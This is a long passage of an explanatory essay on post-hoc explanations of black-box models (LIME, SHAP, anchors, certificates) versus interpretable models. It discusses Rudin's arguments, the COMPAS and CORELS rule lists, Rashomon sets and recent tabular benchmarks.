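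*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on a data set with two features. LIME's surrogates matched the black box worse close to the input than over the whole space, because features that matter everywhere hid those that matter only locally. Laugel and colleagues propose searching outwards from the input until the output changes, then sampling around that point on the boundary. The sample then contains both outputs, which would also avoid the one-leaf trees described above. On a credit data set, this raised the average local fidelity score from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Weighting close inputs more heavily in LIME raised it only to 0.70.

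*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) also changes the surrogate. It samples directly inside a ball around the input and fits a sum of bent lines. For example, one term might be zero for debt payments up to 500 and rise steadily above that. Its error was on average 65% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits an ordinary weighted sum, reduces LIME's error by 47%, and the bent lines remove about a third of what remains. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing better inputs, which does not make the explanation harder to read.

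*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares three surrogates on eight data sets. Its neural trees start as ordinary decision trees, and training softens their tests and adjusts all the tests together. The figures below are R² values, which measure how closely each surrogate matches a neural network's outputs near the inputs being explained.

| Data set | Weighted sum | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
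|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |

The neural tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight data sets, but on Ames Housing a plain weighted sum was clearly better. On Digits, even the neural tree left over 40% of the variance unexplained. Its explanations there also varied more between runs, with an average similarity of 0.82 between repeated explanations of the same input, compared with 0.98 for weighted sums.

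### How to score a local explanation

Local fidelity depends on where one measures it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, which found twice as much disagreement close to the explained inputs as over the whole neighbourhood, proposes comparing each surrogate with a constant prediction:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared disagreement) / (constant's squared disagreement).

A score of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the black box, and 0 means it does no better than a constant prediction. The average score was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 near the explained inputs. The low score near the inputs has little effect on the overall score because that experiment's sampling put only about 4% of the test points in the innermost region.

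The generated inputs can also be impossible. In a test with five numerical features from the Adult data, about 73% of the inputs broke a physical constraint, for example by having negative capital gains. That is roughly the rate one would expect, because most people have no capital gains or losses, so random noise makes each figure negative about half the time and at least one negative about three-quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between features did not help.

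Local surrogates can also match the black box about equally well while explaining the same prediction differently. For 250 people in the same data, changing the sampling procedure altered the surrogates' weights without a comparable change in fidelity. Explaining one prediction at a time therefore does not remove the problem seen in the global trees whose structure changed with every extraction.

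### One path through a tree too large to build

The methods so far fit a new surrogate to each input. Blanc and colleagues instead explain a prediction by the path its input takes through one surrogate tree for the whole model. This can work even if the tree is far too large to build, because a single path through it can still be short.

They call the explanation a certificate. It is a set C of features that nearly determines the output once they have the values they have in x. Formally, C is a certificate of size k with error ε if it contains at most k features and

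Pr[f(y) ≠ f(x), given that y agrees with x on C] ≤ ε,

where y is a random input. A certificate is thus an anchor with a precision of at least 1 − ε, whose rule fixes each feature in C at its value in x.

In the lending tree described at the start, the applicant with one late payment, a low income and large debts followed a path with three tests. Her income and debts are a certificate with no error, because the tree refuses everyone with a low income and large debts, however many late payments they have. If the two results of each test are equally likely and the tests are independent of each other, her low income alone is a certificate with an error of 25%. Allowing some error can make an explanation much shorter. For some functions, a single feature is a certificate with an error of 1%, while the only certificate with no error contains every feature.

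The algorithm builds the set one feature at a time:

1. Start with no features fixed.
2. Query the black box to estimate, for every remaining feature, how much fixing it would make the output less sensitive to random changes in the others.
3. Add the best feature to the set and fix it at its value in x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set reaches a chosen size.
5. Generate random inputs that agree with x on the set, and check that the black box gives them the same output as x often enough. If so, return the set. Otherwise, report failure.

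The score in step 2 uses noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each feature has a probability p of getting a new random value. A feature's score is the noise sensitivity before fixing the feature minus the average of the noise sensitivities after fixing it to yes and after fixing it to no. Because the score averages over both answers, two people with the same values on the features chosen so far get the same next feature. All the explanations are therefore paths through one tree and cannot contradict one another as LIME's can. Building the first few levels of that tree also gives a partial picture of the whole model.

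The original anchor method is also greedy, but it adds whichever feature most increases precision. It therefore fails, as greedy tree growth does, on the function that outputs yes when exactly one of two features is yes. If there are 98 other, irrelevant features, it may add all of them, because fixing any one of the 100 features leaves the precision at 50%. With p = 0.2, the black box's noise sensitivity is 0.18. Fixing either relevant feature lowers it to 0.10, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, so Blanc and colleagues' algorithm finds both relevant features in two steps.

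For all but a small share δ of inputs, the algorithm provably finds a certificate whose size depends on ε, δ and the average size of the smallest certificates without error, but not on the total number of features. The proof relies on a theorem Smyth published in 2002, that a fairly shallow tree can approximate any function that has small certificates for most inputs. If the tree disagrees with the black box on only 0.5% of inputs, then leaves where it disagrees on more than 5% can contain at most 10% of inputs. The path to the leaf is therefore a good certificate for most inputs.

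The guarantee is too loose to be practical. With an average certificate size of two, ε and δ at 10%, and the hidden constants set to 1, the proof only limits the depth of the approximating tree to four billion billion tests. Users can still choose a small limit and rely on step 5, which catches certificates that don't work.

The analysis also assumes that all features are yes/no and that every combination is equally common. Real applicants are not distributed that way, so a certificate with a 5% error over all combinations may be wrong much more often about people who actually apply. The method helps only when short certificates exist, and majority votes and parity have no short, error-free certificates.

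### An explanation that fits here fails somewhere else

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, fit a weighted sum to the black box around an input. The methods differ in which variations of the input they use and how they measure the mismatch between the sum and the black box. This helps explain why they often give different explanations of the same prediction, and it leads to a limit that applies to all of them.

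Let G be the class of permitted explanations, and define the distance between the black box f and the class as

d(f, G) = the smallest, over all g in G, of the largest error of g on any input.

The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues states that if an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). This follows because the explanation belongs to G, and every member of G has an error of at least d(f, G) on some input. Any neighbourhood that includes this input satisfies the theorem.

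If the function is x² between −1 and 1 and the permitted explanations are straight lines, the best line for the whole range is the constant 0.5. Its largest error is 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. The line x − 0.25 is an excellent explanation near x = 0.5, with an error of at most 0.01 between 0.4 and 0.6, but its error at x = −1 is 2.25.

If the black box is a straight line, one explanation can be right everywhere, so the distance is zero and the theorem does not apply. The distance is above zero exactly when no permitted explanation matches the black box on every input. The theorem therefore applies whenever the black box is more complicated than the permitted explanations, which is the usual reason for wanting a local explanation.

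The theorem does not show that the failure matters. For yes/no outputs, where an error is either 0 or 1, it guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, much like Rao's result about explanations simpler than the model. That input may describe an applicant who could never exist. In practice, a local explanation should come with a description of the region it covers, because being accurate there does not guarantee that it is accurate elsewhere.

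The choice of neighbourhood also decides which method looks best. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then changed the features that each method had rated least important and measured how much the output changed. The methods did best on the kind of change they were designed for. When the researchers set the features to zero, LIME and the version of SHAP they tested were among the best. When they added small amounts of noise instead, two methods based on the network's gradient (how fast its output changes with each feature) did best.

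### What a reader can conclude from a local explanation

A person who receives an explanation usually wants to draw conclusions about other inputs, such as the same loan application with a higher income. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine when this is possible. They assume the person knows the class of models the lender uses, but not which model in that class.

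The output for x already rules out some models. Let P be the set of models that give that output at x, and let E be the subset for which the explanation at x is also valid. Draw n other inputs at random. The explanation is informative for that n if, with probability above zero, some model in P gives a list of outputs on those inputs that no model in E can give. Otherwise it is uninformative. For example, an explanation that only repeats the output is uninformative because P and E are then identical.

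For axis-aligned trees, Günther and colleagues prove the following results.

| Explanation | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | uninformative | informative |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 100% | informative | informative |
| Any input with a different output | uninformative | informative |
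| The closest input with a different output | informative | informative |

The proof for anchors shows how such an explanation can fail. Suppose an applicant learns from an anchor that the model refuses 95% of people with incomes below 3,000 and debt payments above 500. For any 1,000 such people, a deep enough tree can put each of them in a tiny leaf of their own and approve them all, yet still refuse 95% of everyone who satisfies the rule, because those leaves contain almost nobody else. It could also refuse all 1,000 or approve any selection of them, so the anchor rules out no combination of decisions for these people. A tree with at most three levels cannot do this because it has at most eight leaves.

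SHAP fails for a similar reason. A person's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that person. A deep tree can change its outputs for any finite list of other people without changing that person's SHAP values.

The two exceptions in the table are hard to use. An anchor with 100% precision guarantees the output in a region, but with only query access, confirming the guarantee can require checking every combination of the remaining features. The closest counterfactual also guarantees the output in a region, since every point closer to x must have the same output as x, but practical search methods don't reliably find the closest one. Günther and colleagues show that the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors do not overlap.

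These theorems undercut the idea that local methods make simple models unnecessary. If the model could be any function, the applicant cannot conclude anything for certain about other cases from SHAP values or an ordinary anchor. She needs a guarantee that the model is not too complicated, and the lender can give one only if it has limited the model in some way.

The guarantee does not require a readable model, though. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone with a score above zero, and its score changes by at most 0.001 per unit of monthly debt payments. If a counterfactual has a score of 0.3, every application that differs from it only in monthly debt payments, and by less than 300, is also approved. A large neural network could satisfy such a limit. Günther and colleagues prove a general version of this result for functions that can change only at a limited rate, as long as the explanation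 includes the counterfactual's score.

SHAP values can be "informative" without being useful. They are informative about trees with at most 30 levels, because that class has a known depth limit, but such a tree can have a billion leaves. The proof considers samples with more inputs than the tree can have leaves, and it does not show that the SHAP values rule out anything for smaller samples. Every tree stored on a computer also has some finite depth. The theorems therefore distinguish models with a known limit from models without one, which is very different from distinguishing readable models from unreadable ones.

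### How strict the standard is, and where explanations help anyway

The definition of an informative explanation is lenient in that the explanation only has to rule out one list of outputs, even if that list concerns only a tiny region around x. An explanation that fails this test rules out nothing that was possible before. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient for a good explanation.

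But under this test, only what a reader can rule out with certainty counts as information, and most knowledge about black boxes is less certain than that. For the anchor with 95% precision, if someone draws a new person at random from those who satisfy the rule, the model refuses that person with a probability of 95%, however deep the tree is. Most people would call this information, but it doesn't count under the test because it doesn't make any particular list of outputs impossible. By the same standard, a record of the model's outputs for a million randomly chosen applicants would be uninformative about everyone else, even though statisticians routinely estimate error rates from such records. Günther and colleagues leave a version of the test based on high probability to future work.

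The results therefore count most strongly against using a local explanation as proof in an individual case. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know how the model treats specific other applications, including her own with one figure changed, and she usually cannot query the model to find out. She cannot conclude from a SHAP value for income that a higher income would have led to approval.

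A local explanation, like an extracted tree, is useful to a developer as long as it suggests a good experiment on the black box. Günther and colleagues accept local explanations as a heuristic for debugging and exploring data. Ribeiro and colleagues report that non-experts recruited online used LIME's explanations to pick which of two models would work better on new data. Non-experts recruited the same way also used them to identify features whose removal would improve the model. In both tasks, the choice can be checked on new data.

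## Building an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box

If a lender makes its decisions with a small tree, a refused applicant can see from the tree whether a higher income would have changed the result. She could not establish this from SHAP values or ordinary anchors. However, the lender may lose accuracy by using a small tree, and researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters.

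### The case for an unrestricted model

A readable model can contain only as much as a person can take in, and Ribeiro and colleagues argue that many tasks need more. To judge whether a sentence is positive, a model has to handle thousands of words and combinations such as "not bad", which no short rule list or small tree can cover. Images and sound are at least as difficult. If the explanation is separate from the model, the builder can use whichever model predicts best, and its predictions don't get worse when no simple explanation fits.

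Ribeiro and colleagues also want to be free to choose the form of an explanation. A black box can be explained to a statistician with a list of weights and to an applicant with a counterfactual, whereas a rule list gives every reader rules, at a level of detail its builder fixed in advance. But explanation methods that only need to query a model also work on readable models. A lender with a small tree can find the closest counterfactual exactly, by comparing the applicant with every leaf that approves. Freedom to choose the form also carries a risk. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, the share of readers who trusted the same model ranged from 10% to 88% depending on which explanation they saw, although the explanations had almost equal fidelity.

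The argument about features is harder to answer. A small tree that tests the numbers a network uses to represent words would mean nothing to a reader, whereas LIME can show how deleting a word changes the output. That may be all the reader wants to know, but it doesn't describe what the network computes.

Explaining a black box with charts also has a practical advantage. A company that replaces its random forest with a neural network can keep showing staff the same kind of chart, while staff who have learned to read a rule list would need retraining to read a different type of model. The company can also use the charts to compare a readable candidate model with an unreadable one. Rudin replies that the company then has two models to troubleshoot, the black box and its explanation.

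Ribeiro and colleagues concede several exceptions. Where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal. In some applications, readability matters much more than accuracy, and in others a readable model with a few carefully built features is as accurate as any black box. Builders can also incorporate users' corrections into a readable model more easily. Rudin in effect argues that these exceptions are the norm for high-stakes decisions based on tables of meaningful features.

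### The case against explaining a black box

Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains, because it could then replace the model. Every explanation of a true black box must therefore be wrong somewhere, and people cannot trust it if they don't know where it is wrong.

The lender has both the network's output and the surrogate tree's output for each applicant, so it can withhold the tree's explanation whenever the two differ. But this check can't detect cases where the tree reaches the same output as the network in a different way. Rudin considers these cases the more important problem, and gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race, a surrogate could reproduce most of the model's predictions with a rule about race that the model doesn't contain.

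An explanation can also be correct but too incomplete to help. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that affected a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

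Both parts of Rudin's case appear in the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Experts designed it from surveys instead of training it on data. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the company published it, so COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret.

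The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, age and criminal history. The approximation depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all.

A linear approximation can summarise a score's outputs correctly and still misidentify the features the score uses. Suppose a score depends only on age, and gives 8 points at age 20 and 4 points at both 30 and 40. Half of group A is aged 20 and the other half 40, while everyone in group B is 30. The average age is 30 in both groups, but a linear model with one term for age and one for group membership gives group A two extra points, because a straight line cannot follow the drop between 20 and 30. Group A does receive higher scores on average, 6 points compared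 with 4, but the score does not use group membership. Comparing the score's error rates between groups avoids this problem, because error rates can be measured without knowing how the score works.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS produced from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
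2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, each additional rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, the algorithm found the best possible list and proved it optimal in under a minute.

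The list and COMPAS had similar true and false positive rates, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and the list uses only age, sex and prior offences. The extra factors create more opportunities for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one error 73% of the time, compared with 3% for a form with three. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. The list leaves it out too, but anyone who reads the list can see that. They can also see, and object to, the rule that applies only to men.

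The comparison shows that the list could replace COMPAS in Broward County, but the list does not explain COMPAS. If both were 65% accurate, for example, they could disagree about as many as 70% of defendants. Because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, matching it doesn't show that the list would match the best black box. For that claim, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

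### Why an accurate simple model might exist

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. For a class of models F and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = all f in F with error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ.

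The Rashomon set contains the models in a class F that are almost as accurate as the best model in F. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set. Rudin argues that when the set is large, it probably contains an interpretable model.

One way to justify this is to treat the readable models as a random sample of all models. If a share r of all models is nearly optimal, the probability that none of k readable models is nearly optimal is (1 − r)^k. If r is 1%, 459 readable models give a 99% chance that at least one is nearly optimal.

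Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove a theorem along these lines in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, although they call the sampling assumption artificial. The theorem can't support the argument alone, because even the "large" ratios they measured among trees of depth seven were only about 10^−39. At that ratio, one would need about 5 × 10^39 readable models, but there are only about 10^24 complete trees with four levels of tests on 20 yes/no features.

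A better justification uses distances between models. Suppose every complex model has a readable model within distance δ of it. If a complex model and all the models within δ of it are good, then at least one good model is readable. A large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a complex model together with all the models within δ of it.

The conclusion depends on the readable models closely approximating all the complex ones. Small axis-aligned trees cannot closely approximate a sum of twenty features, but additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, express it exactly. The argument therefore supports looking for some kind of readable model, but does not show that a small tree will suffice. The existence of many good models also does not guarantee that any of them is simple, since a long table of arbitrary entries has countless equally complex near-copies that fit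 about as well.

Semenova and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in 38 data sets. They trained logistic regression, CART trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on each one. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data. Whenever the ratio was large, all five methods, including the two simpler ones, performed within about five percentage points of one another. The methods sometimes also performed alike when the measured ratio was small.

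The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, turns this into a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model may do so too. The test is easy to run, but five points is a wide margin for "about equally well". In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the network beat an ordinary tree by less than that on protein coding and on voting records.

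### The role of noise

Outcomes such as repayment or arrest are partly random, so two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this noise leads to simpler models in four steps.

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases and someone flips 20% of the outcomes at random, its error rises to 23% and the variance of its errors from about 0.05 to 0.18.
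2. Higher variance widens the likely gap between performance on training data and on new data. In this example, the main term in the bound on that gap nearly doubles.
3. The analyst notices the gap during validation and switches to a simpler class of models. On four real data sets, the tree depth that worked best in validation fell as the researchers added noise.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly optimal, so an even simpler one may also do well. The researchers proved this for trees under certain assumptions, and the Rashomon ratio fell with complexity on all 19 data sets they examined.

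They also tested the effect of noise by flipping up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets and listing every nearly optimal sparse tree of depth 4. On average, the number of such trees grew with the noise. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments of this kind.

Part of the effect is arithmetic. If a share ρ of outcomes flips at random, the difference in accuracy between two fixed models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. For example, if 20% of outcomes flip, a black box with 88% accuracy drops to 72.8% and a tree with 84% drops to 70.4%, so the gap falls from 4 points to 2.4. Whether the tree is then almost as good depends on the source of the noise. If what happens to borrowers is truly unpredictable, the real difference is 2.4 points. If clerks recorded the wrong outcomes, the tree is still 4 points worse at predicting what actually happened,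 even though the gap measured against the records is only 2.4.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses noise to explain why the two sides of the debate have different experiences. In noisy problems, many methods reach the same limited accuracy. Image recognition has little noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and complex networks have a large advantage there. Rudin also recounts a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley's readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data.

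Recent algorithms let users choose among the nearly optimal trees instead of accepting the first one found. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an algorithm that generates these trees in order of quality, so a user can stop after the best few hundred. The algorithm can also rate the trees on fairness. The method from Heile and colleagues makes it feasible to list nearly optimal trees for larger data sets. According to *Falling Trees* (2026), other research from 2026 finds that Rashomon sets include models that also do well on fairness, robustness or privacy.

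Rudin regards this choice as an advantage because an expert can pick the tree that makes the most sense. It is less welcome to defendants whose results depend on which model is picked. Marx and colleagues found that almost equally accurate models can conflict on many defendants. A readable model does not remove this arbitrariness, but it lets people see which rule the court chose.

### Replacing a model is easier than copying it

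The Rashomon argument concerns models that predict the true outcome, whereas a surrogate approximates one particular, already chosen function. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that approximating such a function with a simpler one probably does involve a trade-off between simplicity and fit.

A replacement has more freedom than a surrogate because it may disagree with the black box about any borrower whose outcome is hard to predict, as long as it is right about as often. For a surrogate, every such disagreement is an error. Noise in the outcomes therefore gives the replacement more room to differ, but it doesn't make the surrogate's task easier, because a deterministic black box gives a definite output even for a borrower who is as likely to default as to repay. An accurate small tree may exist for the lender's loans even if no small tree copies the lender's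 network faithfully, but it would not explain the network's past refusals.

### The cost in accuracy on tables

The measured loss in performance from using a readable model depends heavily on how strictly a study limits the model's size. A 2022 comparison on 90 two-class data sets set a very strict limit, allowing its readable decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions at most seven nodes, rules or coefficients. The black boxes were random forests, support vector machines, neural networks, and versions of the simple models with more than 50 elements. The researchers trained the models on 75% of each data set and tested them on the rest.

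The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 data sets. The difference was small on most data sets, but the black box won by a very large margin on a few, and the readable model won by a wide margin on a few others. The black boxes had a bigger advantage where a straight boundary could not separate the classes. They had a smaller one where more of the data was irrelevant noise, which fits Rudin's account of noisy problems.

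The same researchers trained readable surrogates on the predictions of the best black box. On average, these surrogates predicted the true outcomes slightly better than readable models trained directly on the data. The advantage appeared on the data sets where a black box had done best, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some noise. But the study used test scores to choose the best of five kinds of surrogate and the best of only three kinds of directly trained model. Having more candidates raises the expected top score by luck alone, so part of the advantage may come from the study's design. The study also did not include optimal trees or additive models, so it is uncertain whether the surrogates would have beaten them.

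Additive models do much better than seven-element models. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns a curve for each feature and adds up the values, sometimes with terms for pairs of features. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared EBMs with two boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and XGBoost, by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real data sets, EBMs averaged 0.9080, LightGBM averaged 0.9094, and XGBoost was within 0.0001 of the EBMs. On 16 synthetic data sets, the EBMs scored higher than both.

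These EBMs had an average of 2,278 components on the real data, mostly entries in the tables that store the curves. A lender can look at the curve for income and see where it rises, but nobody could work through the whole model by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* therefore classifies EBMs as decomposable, and only trees and short formulas as simulatable. The AUC comparison also included more compact models with roughly 100 components. The two of these that the paper proposes trailed the leading methods by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points over all 40 data sets.

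*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also shows that no single readable model is best for every task. It compares 16 methods on 137 data sets with numerical outcomes and 79 with two classes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best on the numerical tasks. On the classification tasks, where the methods included provably optimal sparse trees, no stable ranking emerged, and properties of the data did not reliably predict which method would do best. The methods that enforced small models took considerably longer to train. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't show whether readable models are less accurate than black boxes.

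*TabArena* (2025) compares black boxes with linear models on 51 data sets. It uses Elo ratings, which measure how often one competitor beats another, as in chess. A gap of 400 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). A default random forest is rated 1,000. The models below are tuned, and each entry combines several versions of a model.

| Model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
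|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

The last column implies that LightGBM's errors were typically about a quarter smaller than the linear model's, so an error of 10% would fall to about 7.6%. Using the linear model therefore means a substantial loss of accuracy, but this only partly contradicts Rudin, who considers plain linear models too simple for most problems. In a linear model, the predicted risk of reoffending has to change by the same amount for every year of age, whereas in an additive model it can fall steeply in the twenties and then level off.

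Tabular foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees. These large networks train on many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new one. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a rating of 1,859 for TabPFN-3.5, which won 92% of its comparisons with other methods. Stronger models had appeared by November 2026. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1,904 for its own model, which placed fourth among 109 entries. These results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's 2025 statement that very complex networks had made no progress on many noisy problems.

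However, a model can earn a high rating by winning often but by small margins. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) rates its new model 235 points above its predecessor, TabPFN-3, which implies a win rate of about 79%. The best method's error was on average 7.0% below the new model's and 11.0% below the old one's, so the new model reduced the error by only about 4%, for example from 10% to 9.6%. Whether that justifies a black box depends on the application, but readable models now compete with stronger black boxes than they did in 2019.

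The foundation models are also harder to understand than the boosted trees they outperformed. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some interpretable structure in TabPFN's internal activations, but notes that researchers still understand very little about how such models reach their predictions. *XNNTab* (2025) tries to make a neural network readable while keeping its flexibility. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the network's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. XNNTab beat conventional readable models on nearly all of its data sets and equalled the black boxes on some, but was slightly less accurate than XGBoost and random forests on one.

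### Networks designed to be readable

Small decision trees over raw pixels are not a serious option for photographs, since they perform far worse than a neural network even on handwritten digits. Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense for pixels, and proposes a different kind of interpretable model for images, based on how experts explain their judgments.

Prototype networks classify a bird much as an expert might, by comparing parts such as its head and throat with those of known species. During training, the network selects parts of training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it finds the parts that most resemble each prototype. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. Because the prediction is computed from these similarities, they cannot be inconsistent with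 it, as a post-hoc explanation can be.

Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the networks they were derived from, though harder to train. The 2021 survey treats the similar accuracy as evidence that image networks have Rashomon sets too. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a viewer can see that it matched a bird's throat to a prototype without knowing whether colour, texture or lighting produced the match. Rudin criticises saliency maps for showing which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it, and that criticism also applies to this matching step.

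Concept-based networks explain predictions with named concepts instead of example images. The first part of the network scores concepts such as "striped breast" or "curved beak", and a simple model predicts the species from those scores. A user who sees a wrong score can correct it and see how the prediction changes. Training requires images labelled with the concepts, and the part that computes the scores from pixels is still a black box. The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest, since the network learns to use whatever helps to predict the species.

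Language is harder still, because no short list of concepts covers everything a text can be about. In November 2025, OpenAI published research on weight-sparse transformers, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so researchers can trace how the network performs a simple task, such as closing quoted text in code with the right kind of quotation mark. The parts responsible for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

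Making the weights sparser made the models easier to read but less capable, and matching an ordinary transformer took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method also did not let anyone read a whole model. The researchers traced one task at a time, which is more like following single paths through a huge decision tree than reading a small one.

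### What a builder should ask first

Before choosing a black box, a builder should check whether it is more accurate than good interpretable models trained on the same data. These should include an additive model and an optimised tree, not just a linear model or a tree built with CART, a method from 1984. Rudin describes a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Black boxes turned out to be no more accurate on that data, and an additive model won a prize.

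The test set has to be large enough to detect a difference in accuracy between the two models. If they disagree on 10% of cases, a one-point gap in accuracy is statistically significant only with at least about 3,800 test cases. Many credit and medical data sets are smaller than that, so a builder who chooses a black box for such a gap may be giving up readability for a difference that is due to chance.

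If the accuracy gap is real, the builder can work out its effect. For a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, a gap of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions. The builder should weigh those errors against the improvements people could make if they understood the model. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed data set differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. A black box was still useful as a benchmark for how much accuracy was possible.

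The builder also needs to know who will read the explanation and what the law requires. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to explain why they refused credit. It suggests that readable models are the only option where such laws apply. Rudin is less sure that laws go this far. She reads the European Union's data protection rules as requiring only an explanation, and finds it unclear whether it has to be accurate. Even a lender that must give each refused applicant a true reason does not necessarily need a model that fits on one page. It could use hundreds of separate conditions for refusal and show each refused applicant one that they met, since any one condition is enough to justify the decision regardless of the others.

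Building a readable model also takes time and expertise. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the points, before an optimisation program helped him finish it. A company may have little reason to do this work if it earns money from a secret formula and its mistakes harm defendants or patients instead. Rudin therefore proposes that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable models were.
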